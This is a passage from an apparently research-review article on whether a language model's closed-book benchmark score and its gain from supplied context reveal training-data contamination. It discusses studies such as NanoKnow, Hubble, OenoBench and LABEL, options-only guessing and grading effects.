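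| Llama 2 13B | 13.1% | 81.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 15.2% | 88.8% | 0.0% | 25.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.3% | 92.3% | 1.1% | 36.7% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 15.5% | 77.9% | 5.6% | 45.8% |
| ChatGLM2 6B | 14.7% | 85.0% | 0.0% | 5.6% |

With strict scoring, Llama 2 13B got nothing right with or without the passage, so its context gain was zero. With loose scoring, the gain was 68 points. The strict closed-book score doesn't measure this model's knowledge, since the model also scored zero when the passage supplied the answer. But answer format can't be the main reason for the low closed-book scores under loose scoring, because the same models reproduced the answers to most questions once they had the passage.

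The admissions site is public, so a web crawl could have included it, but a fact such as the number of places on one programme in 2016 may appear on only one or two pages. Some of the sample questions that Wang and colleagues print, such as "What majors does the School of Philosophy offer?", also can't be answered without knowing which university they are about. Supplying the passage solves both problems, because it contains the fact and usually makes clear which university is meant. The large gain from context therefore can't show which problem caused the low closed-book score.

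For another set of questions in the benchmark, Wang and colleagues manually removed those that models could answer from their own knowledge. A low closed-book score on such a set partly reflects this filtering, and would even if the whole website had been in the training data.

Financial questions raise similar problems. *FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023) contains 10,231 questions about 40 US public companies, with evidence from the companies' filings. On a sample of 150 questions, a leading model with a retrieval system answered wrongly or refused to answer 81% of the time. This figure combines failed searches, misreadings and refusals, so it doesn't show whether the model had seen the filings in pretraining, and it isn't comparable with the closed-book scores above.

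A low closed-book score on FinanceBench would also be hard to interpret. According to *Bad Genius* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test AI agents, some FinanceBench questions require calculating the ratio of two figures from a financial statement. A model that had trained on the statement would still need to recall both figures exactly and divide one by the other.

### A near-zero score on Wikipedia questions

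Datasets on general subjects can also score low without context. Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *More Documents, Same Length*, studied whether models do worse when the same amount of text is spread over more documents. They used 2,417 questions from MuSiQue, which is based on Wikipedia. They also ran the questions with no documents to check that the models weren't answering from memory, and measured F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

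| Model | Supporting documents only | No documents | Context gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 72B | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Levy and colleagues summarised the scores without documents as about 0.02 and said that they eased the concern about contamination. This is reasonable for their experiment. Models that score 0.02 from memory get little help from it, so memory is unlikely to have distorted the comparison between few and many documents.

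The scores are much weaker evidence that MuSiQue was not in the training data. Fang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models matched the reference exactly on 7–12% of MuSiQue questions without context. F1 can't be lower than exact match on the same answers, so their F1 would have been at least 0.07, compared with 0.01 for Qwen2 72B. These models were newer and may have received different questions, but Qwen2.5 7B is unlikely to know far more about Wikipedia than Qwen2 72B.

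The prompts or the style of the answers may explain much of the difference. F1 penalises extra words, so a 20-word sentence that contains a correct one-word answer scores only about 0.1. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.19 even when given exactly the documents it needed, which could reflect wordy answers as well as poor reading. In the Qwen and Gemma families, the smaller model scored higher than the larger one without documents. The larger models probably know more, so their lower scores may mean that they declined to answer more often.

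### A wine benchmark with high closed-book scores

Wine is a good test of whether specialised subjects score low because models have not encountered them. For *OenoBench*, Khudov (2026) collected 38,104 facts about regions, grapes, producers and winemaking, and used language models to turn them into multiple-choice questions. The final benchmark has 3,266 questions with four options each. Sixteen model configurations scored between 53% and 84%, far above the 25% expected from guessing.

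Khudov also had a panel of three models, from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, attempt each question without the fact behind it. The panel flagged 1,601 questions, or 49%, as solvable closed-book, while a similar filter in *RECON* flagged 11.8% of questions about case files. Whether a question needs its document evidently depends on who is answering it. A human reviewer could solve only about 12% of a sample of the wine questions without the source, while the panel judged about 83% of them solvable.

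*OenoBench* reports that models scored 32.6 percentage points higher on average on the closed-book questions than on the "contextual" ones. The "contextual" questions are the 1,665 that the panel did not flag, and Khudov does not describe including a passage in the prompt for either group. The gap shows that questions some leading models can answer from memory are also easier for other models, several of them from the same families. It does not measure how much context improves scores.

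The scores on both groups appear to be closed-book. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.7 still got about 70% of the "contextual" questions right, so they could often answer even those from memory or by eliminating options.

Exposure to the questions themselves can't plausibly explain these results. Khudov generated them in April and early May 2026 and ran the evaluation on 3 May, so the models could hardly have trained on them. The models may well have trained on the underlying facts, though, because about 65% came from Wikipedia and its companion database, Wikidata. Wine is a specialised subject, but much of what the benchmark covers is in the most widely copied reference works on the web. The multiple-choice format also helps the models, since recognising a grape's name is easier than producing it.

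Scores also varied greatly within the subject. The panel flagged nearly all the entry-level questions but only about 12% of the expert ones. A model had re-rated the difficulty of many questions, so the levels aren't an independent measure. Still, a dataset's subject seems to be a poor guide to its closed-book score, and probably a worse one than how widely known its individual facts are.

### What a drug treats and when it is dangerous

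*LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) tested this more directly by comparing indications and contraindications for the same drugs, both taken from PrimeKG, a medical database. An indication is a condition that a drug treats, such as type 2 diabetes for metformin. A contraindication is a condition that makes a drug unsafe, such as myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, for the antibiotic ciprofloxacin.

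Rayeed and colleagues checked how often texts about each of hundreds of drugs mention each condition. They then gave Qwen2.5 models of five sizes closed-book questions with five answer options, so random guessing would score 20%.

| Measure | Indications | Contraindications |
|---|---|---|
| Share named in Wikipedia articles | 20.3% | 9.8% |
| Share named in PubMed research abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% |
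| Share named in official US drug labels | 23.7% | 22.9% |
| Accuracy of Qwen2.5 0.5B | 31.5% | 22.2% |
| Accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B | 49.8% | 27.2% |

The largest model answered about half of the questions on indications correctly but did only slightly better than chance on contraindications. Scores on "off-label" uses, for which doctors prescribe a drug without formal approval, fell in between. The share of off-label uses that texts mention also fell between the shares for indications and contraindications.

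The design excludes several alternative explanations for the difference. The two sets of questions have the same format and scoring, and every question names its drug, so none depends on an accompanying document. Rayeed and colleagues wrote the questions after Qwen2.5's release, so earlier exposure to them can't have favoured either set. The difference also doesn't seem to come from trouble understanding warnings. In a separate test of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, a passage that named the condition raised accuracy by 14.2 points for contraindications and 11.1 for indications.

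The most likely explanation is that the models had read about the drugs' uses far more often than their dangers. But Rayeed and colleagues call the link a correlation, because the exact training data of most models is secret. One of their results also suggests that the explanation is incomplete. Among facts that Wikipedia names, Qwen2.5 14B got 84.2% of indications right and only 40.0% of contraindications. The researchers suggest that articles state a drug's uses at the top and put the warnings deep in long lists. Alternatively, other websites may repeat the uses much more often, which a count of Wikipedia articles would miss.

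A model's willingness to guess can also greatly affect its score. In a harder version of the study's test, models could choose "Not enough information to tell". On contraindications, OLMo 2 7B scored 33.0% and Granite 3.1 8B, an IBM model, scored 12.8%. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that Granite knew much less, because it declined to answer 67.5% of the questions, while OLMo rarely declined. On the questions they attempted, Granite was right about 39% of the time and OLMo about 34%.

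### Unseen or just rare?

Some of these explanations are fairly easy to test. Scoring the same answers more leniently shows how much strict matching lowers the score, as it did for the admissions questions, and counting refusals separately shows how much they lower it. A researcher could test whether a question depends on its document by adding the missing name and date, but not the passage, and checking whether the closed-book score rises.

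It is much harder to tell whether a fact was missing from the training data or merely rare, because both give low closed-book scores and large context gains. Comparing small and large models doesn't reliably separate the two cases either. Closed-book scores didn't rise consistently with model size on RepLiQA, whose facts were new to the models, but they also barely rose on contraindications, many of which are printed in public drug labels.

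A low score is evidence that a model wasn't trained on a dataset only if training on it would probably have raised the score. Earlier research that Rayeed and colleagues cite found that accuracy rises with the number of relevant documents in the training data. A model trained on an admissions page once might therefore score about as badly as one never trained on it. For the real specialised datasets here, nobody outside the companies that trained the models can check whether the training data included them.

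Researchers can search a model's training data directly when it is public, as OLMo 2's is. Rayeed and colleagues propose counting how often each drug fact appears in OLMo 2's training data.

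## How well does the closed-book score track exposure when the training data are known?

Public training data let researchers test the inference directly. For *NanoKnow*, Gu and colleagues searched nanochat's pretraining data for the answers to benchmark questions. They compared the models' scores on questions whose answers they found with scores on those whose answers they didn't. The two groups' closed-book scores differed greatly, but their gains from context were almost the same.

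### Finding the answers in the training data

Andrej Karpathy released nanochat in 2025 as a complete, inexpensive example of how to build a chatbot. Its models learn from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The version that Gu and colleagues searched holds about 97 million documents. They took 3,610 questions from Natural Questions and 10,570 from SQuAD, and put each one through three steps:

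1. **Search.** A keyword search engine retrieved the 100 documents that best matched the question.
2. **String match.** A program looked for the reference answer in those documents, ignoring capital letters. It found the answers to 73.9% of Natural Questions and 78.9% of SQuAD.
3. **Model check.** Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, read the 256 words on either side of each match and judged whether the text really answered the question. This left 66.2% of Natural Questions and 70.9% of SQuAD.

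Gu and colleagues call the questions that passed all three steps "supported" and the rest "unsupported". A question about when anyone was last on the Moon is supported because a document states that nobody has walked there since December 1972. A question about the subject of Justin Bieber's song "Love Yourself" is unsupported because the search found the reference answer, Rihanna, in a passage about Icelandic musicians.

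An "unsupported" fact may still be in the corpus. It could be in a document the search ranked 101st, or in one that words the answer differently from the benchmark.

### Scores with and without the answer in the corpus

The table gives exact-match scores for Karpathy's own 1.9-billion-parameter version of nanochat. The context gains are calculated from those scores. Natural Questions has no standard passages, so only SQuAD allows the full comparison.

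| Questions | Closed-book | With SQuAD's paragraph | Context gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, supported | 19.6% | – | – |
| Natural Questions, unsupported | 0.8% | – | – |
| SQuAD, supported | 11.4% | 67.2% | 55.8 points |
| SQuAD, unsupported | 1.5% | 55.4% | 53.9 points |

The closed-book score is about 24 times as high on supported Natural Questions as on unsupported ones, and nearly eight times as high on SQuAD. The context gain on SQuAD is only two points larger for supported questions than for unsupported ones. If a small gain were a sign of exposure, it should be smaller for the supported questions.

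The gains are so similar because the model also did better on supported questions when it had the paragraph, and subtracting one score from the other cancels most of the difference. Gu and colleagues conclude that stored knowledge helps a model even when the answer is in the paragraph. But part of the advantage probably comes from how the answers were scored. The five larger nanochat versions they tested scored 10 to 13 points higher on supported questions by exact match, but only 4 to 6 points higher when a model graded the answers.

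### What a single answer reveals

For Natural Questions, Bayes' rule shows how much one closed-book answer reveals about whether the fact was in the corpus. Before the model answers, the odds are 0.662 / 0.338, or about 1.96. Then:

odds after a correct answer = 1.96 × 0.196 / 0.008 ≈ 48

odds after a wrong answer = 1.96 × 0.804 / 0.992 ≈ 1.59

A correct answer raises the probability that the fact was in the corpus from 66% to about 98%, while a wrong answer lowers it only to about 61%. Of the 3,610 questions, the model gets about 480 right, and only about 10 of those ask for facts that were not in the corpus. It gets about 3,130 wrong, but the corpus contained the facts for about 1,920 of those. On SQuAD, a correct answer raises the probability from 71% to about 95%, and a wrong one lowers it to about 69%.

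The score on a whole dataset is harder to interpret. On questions like these, this model would probably score about 1% if none of the answers were in the corpus and about 20% if all of them were. A score of 10% could mean that half the answers were in the corpus, or that all of them were but in very few documents.

### Doubts about the baseline

The 98% figure relies on the 0.8% score for unsupported questions, and that score may be too low because the labels and the scores both depend on matching the benchmark's exact wording. A question with an awkwardly phrased reference answer is more likely to be labeled unsupported, and the model's answer is also more likely to be marked wrong even if it is correct. The SQuAD results suggest this happens. When the prompt included the paragraph, switching from exact match to a model grader raised the score by 6 points on supported questions and 13 on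 unsupported ones.

The evidence is also partly circular, because Gu and colleagues checked their labels by running the closed-book test on unsupported questions and took the low scores as confirmation that the answers were missing. Those scores therefore aren't fully independent evidence that models fail when answers are missing. The problem is limited, since they didn't use the model's answers to assign the labels. The result also doesn't depend on the exact baseline. If the true score on unsupported questions were 3%, a correct answer would still raise the probability that the training data contained the answer to about 93%.

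The model also didn't train on everything that Gu and colleagues searched. According to the documentation for *nanochat*, the 1.9-billion-parameter model trained on 38 billion tokens, while the corpus has roughly 100 billion. If the model saw a random 38% of the documents, it had a 62% chance of missing a fact that appears in only one document, and about a 9% chance of missing a fact that appears in five. So some supported questions are about facts that the model never encountered, and 19.6% probably understates how often it recalled the facts it did encounter.

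The model may also have learned some answers outside the pretraining corpus, which is all that *NanoKnow* covers. According to the software developer Simon Willison, nanochat's default recipe continues after pretraining with several hundred thousand conversations, exam questions and maths problems.

### How often a model needs to see a fact

Gu and colleagues also counted how many of the 100 documents retrieved for each question contained an answer to it. Closed-book accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than 50 such documents as on questions with one to five. Most supported questions had 20 or fewer.

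The link between frequency and recall was already well established. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured it across several public training sets by counting the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about the city where Dante was born, those are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of TriviaQA questions that had about 10 such documents and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000.

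The counts are rough. Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 documents and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% contained something relevant. They also discarded questions with a count of zero because they suspected matching errors, so their results show how recall grows with exposure but not how a model scores with no exposure.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. They looked at how well people answered Natural Questions with the source text available, and found that people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. They then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a large web collection, and trained another after deleting every relevant document for a sample of TriviaQA questions, which removed about 30% of C4. The second model did much worse on questions that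 originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few, so one could tell almost nothing from those low scores about whether the documents had been in the training data.

The two studies found opposite trends when the model was given a passage. Kandpal and colleagues found that both human accuracy and the model's accuracy with the gold paragraph fell as the number of relevant documents rose. Gu and colleagues found that accuracy with a passage from the training data generally rose with that number. The passages may explain the difference. If a question had only one supporting document and Qwen3-8B had approved it by mistake, the model received a passage without the answer. Such mistakes would lower scores on rare facts the most.

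### How model size changes the evidence

The three smallest nanochat versions, with 561 million parameters each, scored 0.3% to 0.4% closed-book on supported Natural Questions, lower than the 1.9-billion-parameter model scored on *unsupported* questions. Gu and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity to memorise facts. These models had other limitations too. By default they train on about 24 of the corpus's 171 gigabytes, according to Willison's description, and they answered at most 8.6% of supported SQuAD questions even when given the right paragraph. Someone who saw only their closed-book scores might wrongly conclude that the answers were not in the corpus.

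The largest versions, with 2.2 billion parameters, scored 24% to 25% on the same questions. Size may not be the only reason for these scores. The base model trained on about 88 billion tokens (40 per parameter), according to the developer ulanch's *nanochat d34 GGUF*, so it saw more than twice as much of the corpus as the 1.9-billion-parameter model.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, estimated the effects of size and frequency together. They asked models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored how closely each reference matched a real publication, from 0 to 1. For 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, they fitted the formula:

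quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and α, β and γ are constants estimated from the data. The function σ produces an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The formula explained 60% of the variation in quality. Near the middle of the curve, a model with ten times as many parameters scored 0.22 to 0.24 higher in three of the four model families, and ten times as many works on a topic added about 0.08.

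Smith and colleagues did not count how often a topic appears in the training data, so S is only a stand-in for that frequency. Still, the result implies that a small model trained on many texts about a topic and a large model trained on few can get the same score. Estimating exposure from a closed-book score therefore requires accounting for the model's size.

Large models now recall many more obscure facts than nanochat could. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests models on little-known facts for which sources give more than one answer. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters recalled all the documented answers to 5.5% of the questions on average, and the best model with more than a trillion parameters did so for 52.4%. In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a BLOOM model would need over a quintillion (10¹⁸) parameters to match people on the rarer facts in Natural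 Questions. That extrapolation now looks much too pessimistic, although the two tests are too different to compare directly.

Better recall would make a wrong answer more informative. As a hypothetical example, suppose a large model answered 80% of supported questions and 10% of unsupported ones correctly. Starting from the same 66% probability of exposure, a wrong answer would lower it to about 30%, compared with 61% for nanochat. A correct answer would raise it to 94%, slightly less than for nanochat, because a more capable model also guesses better.

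A large model may have learned a fact even if it answers incorrectly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model has not stored from facts that it has stored but can't produce when asked. In Google's Gemma 3 family, failure to store a fact fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter one. Failure to produce a stored fact became more common, peaking at 40% without reasoning and 33% with it.

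### Planting benchmark questions in the training data

*NanoKnow* measures fact exposure, not item exposure. Researchers can learn how the closed-book score responds to item exposure only if they know which benchmark questions the model trained on.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *Hubble*. They planted questions from several benchmarks, including PopQA, a set of short factual questions, in the training data of open models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They randomly assigned each question, followed by its answer, to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and dropped questions that the corpus already contained word for word. Ordinary web text could still teach the underlying facts, but random assignment made this about equally likely for every group, so any difference between the groups should come from the planted questions.

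In Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of the test data was enough to raise closed-book accuracy on PopQA. Accuracy rose more slowly with the number of copies in models trained on 500 billion tokens, because the same copies made up a smaller share of the training data. Commercial models train on far more data. Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens, 30 times the larger Hubble amount, so one copy of a benchmark might have little effect on Llama 3's score.

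Wei and colleagues also tested the effect of timing by training several 1-billion-parameter models with the planted texts included during only one part of training. Texts included only in the first quarter were no longer memorized by the end, while texts included only in the last quarter were memorized more than texts spread throughout training. A benchmark can therefore be in the training data without raising the final score.

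The form of the planted text also mattered. Wei and colleagues trained other models on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with the correct answers included, but the models scored no better than chance on the original questions. Models of both sizes did poorly at this format in general, at least when trained on 100 billion tokens, so the result may not apply to stronger models.

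Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran a similar experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, using questions from seven benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Four copies of a question raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point over held-out questions, and 144 copies raised it by 19. They also inserted rephrased versions of four texts about invented people and events, which the model could hardly have learned about elsewhere. Although these versions repeated the facts many times, over 26 million tokens in all, the final model answered only 25% of the questions about them correctly.

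These experiments show that item exposure can raise a closed-book score. The size of the increase depends on the number of copies, when they appear in training and the size of the training set. Neither team compared scores with and without a passage, so it remains unclear whether item exposure shrinks the context gain.

Evidence is harder to interpret when benchmark questions were not deliberately added to the training data by experimenters. *Gaperon* (2025), which documents a family of French and English models, reports exact copies of 24% of MMLU's questions in OLMo 2's training data, compared with 1% for the first OLMo. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 11 points higher on the humanities questions found in its training data than on the other humanities questions. But Llama 3.1 8B also scored higher on the questions found in OLMo 2's data. Those questions may be easier, or Llama's undisclosed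 training data may also contain them.

The Gaperon researchers also deliberately trained models on benchmark test sets, and this raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on CareQA, a healthcare benchmark they had left out. The model scored 56.3% when test questions made up 16% of the data in the last phase of training. A version trained without the test sets scored 39.4%.

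## What can make a closed-book score high when the benchmark was never seen?

Training on benchmark questions can raise a closed-book score, but a model that has never seen the questions may also do well. It may know the facts from other texts, pick up clues from the wording, guess correctly, or work the answer out. It may also have trained on similar questions after pretraining. The better a model can do in these ways, the weaker a high score is as evidence that the benchmark was in its pretraining data.

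### Common knowledge

A model can learn the answers to SQuAD's questions from Wikipedia, or from any page that repeats the same facts, without training on the dataset. Most of the questions also make sense without their paragraphs. In *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024), two annotators examined 100 SQuAD questions and judged 69 answerable without the context.

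*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tests four base models, which have not been through post-training. After a model answered a question, the researchers let it keep writing and checked whether it produced other questions from the same test set, with their options and answers. The table shows the results for TriviaQA and for OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of basic science. The prompts contained no supporting text.

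| Base model | TriviaQA score | TriviaQA questions reproduced | OpenBookQA score | OpenBookQA questions reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.3% | 95.8% | 0% |
| Hy3-preview | 85.6% | under 0.1% | 94.8% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 84.3% | 0.3% | 88.4% | 0% |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 88.9% | under 0.1% | 98.6% | 85.4% |

All four models scored at least 84% on TriviaQA while reproducing almost none of it. On OpenBookQA, the scores alone did not show which model had memorised the benchmark. The DeepSeek and ERNIE models scored within three points of each other, although one reproduced 85% of the test set and the other none of it.

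The researchers warn that finding no copies doesn't prove the training data were clean. Their test counted only complete, nearly word-for-word matches, and a model might remember an answer without being able to recite the question. But we would expect a model with broad knowledge to do well on trivia and basic science anyway.

Broad knowledge may even help with questions designed to require long web searches. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested search agents (language models that can browse the web) with their search tools switched off. One model, MiniMax M2.5, still correctly answered 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, a difficult browsing benchmark. The paper argues that this is "not merely data contamination", because a model can solve questions it has never seen if it knows enough about the world. That is plausible, but the closed-book test doesn't show how much of the 44.5% came from general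 knowledge.

### Clues in the question or the options

Researchers knew before large language models that some reading tests can be answered without the passage. *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) trained several systems on versions of popular benchmarks that replaced each passage with an unrelated or meaningless one. In the Children's Book Test, a system normally reads 20 sentences from a story and chooses which of ten words is missing from the next sentence. When the missing word was a verb, one system scored 52.5% with the right passage and 55.7% without it, apparently because the sentence was enough to narrow down the verb. On one of the artificial tasks in the bAbI benchmark, the same system scored 93% with the passage and 91% without it.

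These were small networks that learned each task from the benchmark's own training examples, so web-scale pretraining can't explain their scores. Yet the context gain was −3.2 points for the verbs and only 2 for the bAbI task. Treating a small gain as a sign of pretraining contamination would have been wrong in both cases. The gain was much larger on SQuAD, where F1 was 79.1 for the full task and 4.0 without usable passages. A system with little other knowledge can rarely answer SQuAD's questions from their wording alone, so today's higher closed-book scores on SQuAD must come mostly from stored knowledge of some kind.

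Multiple-choice questions contain more clues, because the correct option often differs from the wrong ones in style or subject. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models the options without the question. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the models beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer letter. The largest margin was 33 percentage points, for Llama 2 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

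Balepur and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorised the tests. In one check, they showed a model the question with four identical copies of the correct answer, so only a model that remembered the correct letter could beat the baseline. The models barely did so in a single case. Exact memorisation is therefore an unlikely explanation, though this check would miss a model that had seen the options in a different order.

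Newer models can do this too. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, found that all 12 models they tested scored well above chance from the options alone. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. The models' written reasoning suggests how. Given the options "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle", Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine, reasoning that the others belong in a kitchen. That was correct, although the hidden question was about demonstrating an exothermic reaction. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle.

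In other cases the models generated a guess at the missing question. On ARC, the guess had the same meaning as the real question 83% of the time when the model chose the right option, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong one. A model could reconstruct a question by careful reasoning or because it had seen ARC in training. The researchers couldn't rule out the second explanation, but none of the guesses matched the original wording exactly.

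In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much the options can reveal about the correct answer. They trained a four-billion-parameter model to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it on items held out of training.

| Benchmark | Blind guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50% | 83% |
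| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question instead of four, the extra ones written by GPT-4 Turbo. Options-only accuracy rose slightly despite the lower odds of guessing correctly, probably because the model-written options were easy to recognise.

The figures show which clues are available, but an ordinary model may not use them all. Without the special training, the same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) reports that the rankings of twelve models did not mainly reflect how well they exploited the options.

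### Lucky guesses and lenient grading

Even without clues, some tests give a score well above zero to a model that knows nothing. If a model knows a share K of the answers and guesses the rest with success rate g, its expected score S is:

S = K + (1 − K) × g

Solving for K gives an estimate of how much the model knows:

K = (S − g) / (1 − g)

Shaier and colleagues tested six small models on two sets of four-option exam questions without the supporting text. The highest score was 56.4% on SciQ, a science set, and 32.3% on MedMCQA, a medical one. If guesses are right 25% of the time (g = 25%), these scores correspond to answering about 42% and 10% of the questions correctly without guessing. For yes/no questions g is at least 50%, so a score of 60% corresponds to at most 20%. A model could also score 60% with no relevant knowledge by always answering "yes", if 60% of the reference answers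 are "yes".

Clues in the options further raise g, the chance of guessing correctly. A score of 60% on MMLU corresponds to knowing about 47% of the answers if g is 25%, but only about 34% if g is 39%, the accuracy Chandak and colleagues' model achieved from the options alone.

A model that has never seen a benchmark can also score high on free-form questions if the grading is lenient, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did with its long answers to RepLiQA's questions about invented events.

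Repeated attempts have a similar effect. The 44.5% score on BrowseComp in *LiveBrowseComp* is the share of questions answered correctly in at least one of four attempts. A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly on each attempt would score about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴) this way if its attempts were independent. BrowseComp's answers are probably much harder to guess than that, but with four attempts a model would still get some questions right from weak hunches.

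### Working the answer out

A capable model can combine facts that it learned separately, as in the MuSiQue question about John Kerry's running mate. In *Long Context vs. RAG for LLMs*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o thousands of questions, many of them "multi-hop" questions like this one, without the accompanying text. They removed the questions it answered correctly by exact match, which were 55% of those from 2WikiMultihopQA (called 2WikiMQA above) and 49% of those from HotpotQA, but only 2% of those from QASPER, which asks about the contents of individual research papers.

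A model could score this high by working out the answers. If each question needs two facts and the model has an independent 74% chance of knowing each fact, it will know both for about 55% of questions. A 74% chance seems achievable for facts about well-known people and films. Some questions also ask the model to compare two named things, such as which of two films came out first, and a guess on these is right half the time. A model that had memorised the datasets could also get the same scores.

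The scores also depend on the prompt or the choice of questions. Fang and colleagues also used exact match but got lower closed-book scores from GPT-4o on both 2WikiMQA and HotpotQA.

Models can sometimes work out the text of a test question. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, contains pairs of sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers. One sentence reads "Sarah was a much better surgeon than Maria so _ always got the easier cases", and its twin has "harder" in place of "easier". The four base models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* each reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande's test set, including two that reproduced little of most other benchmarks. The researchers don't count this as evidence of leakage, because a model that sees one sentence in its prompt can write the other without having seen it before.

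### Exposure after pretraining

A model may have trained on a benchmark during instruction tuning even if the benchmark was not in its pretraining data. Instruction tuning teaches a model to follow requests, and developers often build the examples from existing datasets. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) combined several earlier collections into one with 1,836 tasks and about 15 million examples. They tested their models partly on "held-in" tasks, meaning tasks represented in the training mix. These included four question-answering datasets, for which they used separate validation questions.

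This is ordinary practice, and Longpre and colleagues disclose it. But someone who ran a closed-book test on such a model without knowing about the instruction tuning could mistake its effects for contamination of the pretraining data. The model may have learned the dataset's typical subjects and preferred style of answer, which can affect the score a great deal, as GPT-3's results on WebQuestions showed.

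A model can also learn the answers to test questions from paraphrases of them in its training set. This is how BART did so well on the repeated questions in Natural Questions without being trained on the test set.

Test material may also get into post-training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports an experiment with Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks graded by hidden tests. While working on 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared to state rules that were in the hidden tests but not in its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one. For example, one task asked for a harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Vocal ranges are standard textbook material, so this example could reflect general knowledge, but the difference between the two models suggests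 that the newer one had more exposure to the tests. The researchers discuss this exposure as a post-training problem, though the model's outputs don't show at which stage of training it learned the rules.

### Why scores rise with newer models

Closed-book scores on a fixed benchmark often rise from one generation of models to the next, and either contamination or broader knowledge could explain the rise. Copies of a benchmark spread across the web after its release, and newer models train on more recent text, so they are more likely to have seen it. But newer models are also usually larger and train on more text of every kind, so they know more. Larger models also tend to memorise repeated text more easily, whether it comes from a benchmark or an encyclopedia.

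A closed-book score can also rise because of how answers are scored. Shaier and colleagues report that closed-book exact match on SQuAD was 0.3% for GPT-3.5 and 8.7% for GPT-4. But when two annotators graded 100 of GPT-3.5's responses by hand, they judged that 28% answered the question. GPT-4 may have scored higher only because it worded its answers more like the references.

Experiments with model size also leave it unclear whether a model learned the answers from ordinary documents or from the benchmark. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, closed-book accuracy on SQuAD was 11.2% for a model with 135 million parameters, 18.6% at 360 million and 33.4% at 1.7 billion. Counterparts trained on anonymised text never scored above 1.8%, so the higher scores depended on specific facts in the training text. But anonymising the text would also have altered any copies of SQuAD in it, so the experiment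 doesn't show which source the facts came from.

*LiveBrowseComp* argues that models gradually absorb the knowledge that a fixed benchmark requires. To avoid this, its researchers wrote 335 questions that each depend on a fact published in the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% closed-book. Human searchers solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of BrowseComp's, so greater difficulty probably doesn't explain the models' low scores.

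This is good evidence that the new benchmark requires searching, but it doesn't show why the models did well on the old one. The new questions and the facts they asked about were both too recent for the models to have seen in training. Scores would therefore have fallen just as far whether the models had memorised BrowseComp's questions and answers or only knew the underlying facts. Separating these explanations would require new questions about old facts, because a model might know the facts but couldn't have seen the questions.

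### An answerable question is not necessarily a leaked one

Researchers who use closed-book tests to check a benchmark can argue that the cause of a high score often doesn't matter, as with *RECON*'s filter. If a model can answer a question without the documents, a correct answer is poor evidence that a search system found the right ones, wherever the model learned the answer.

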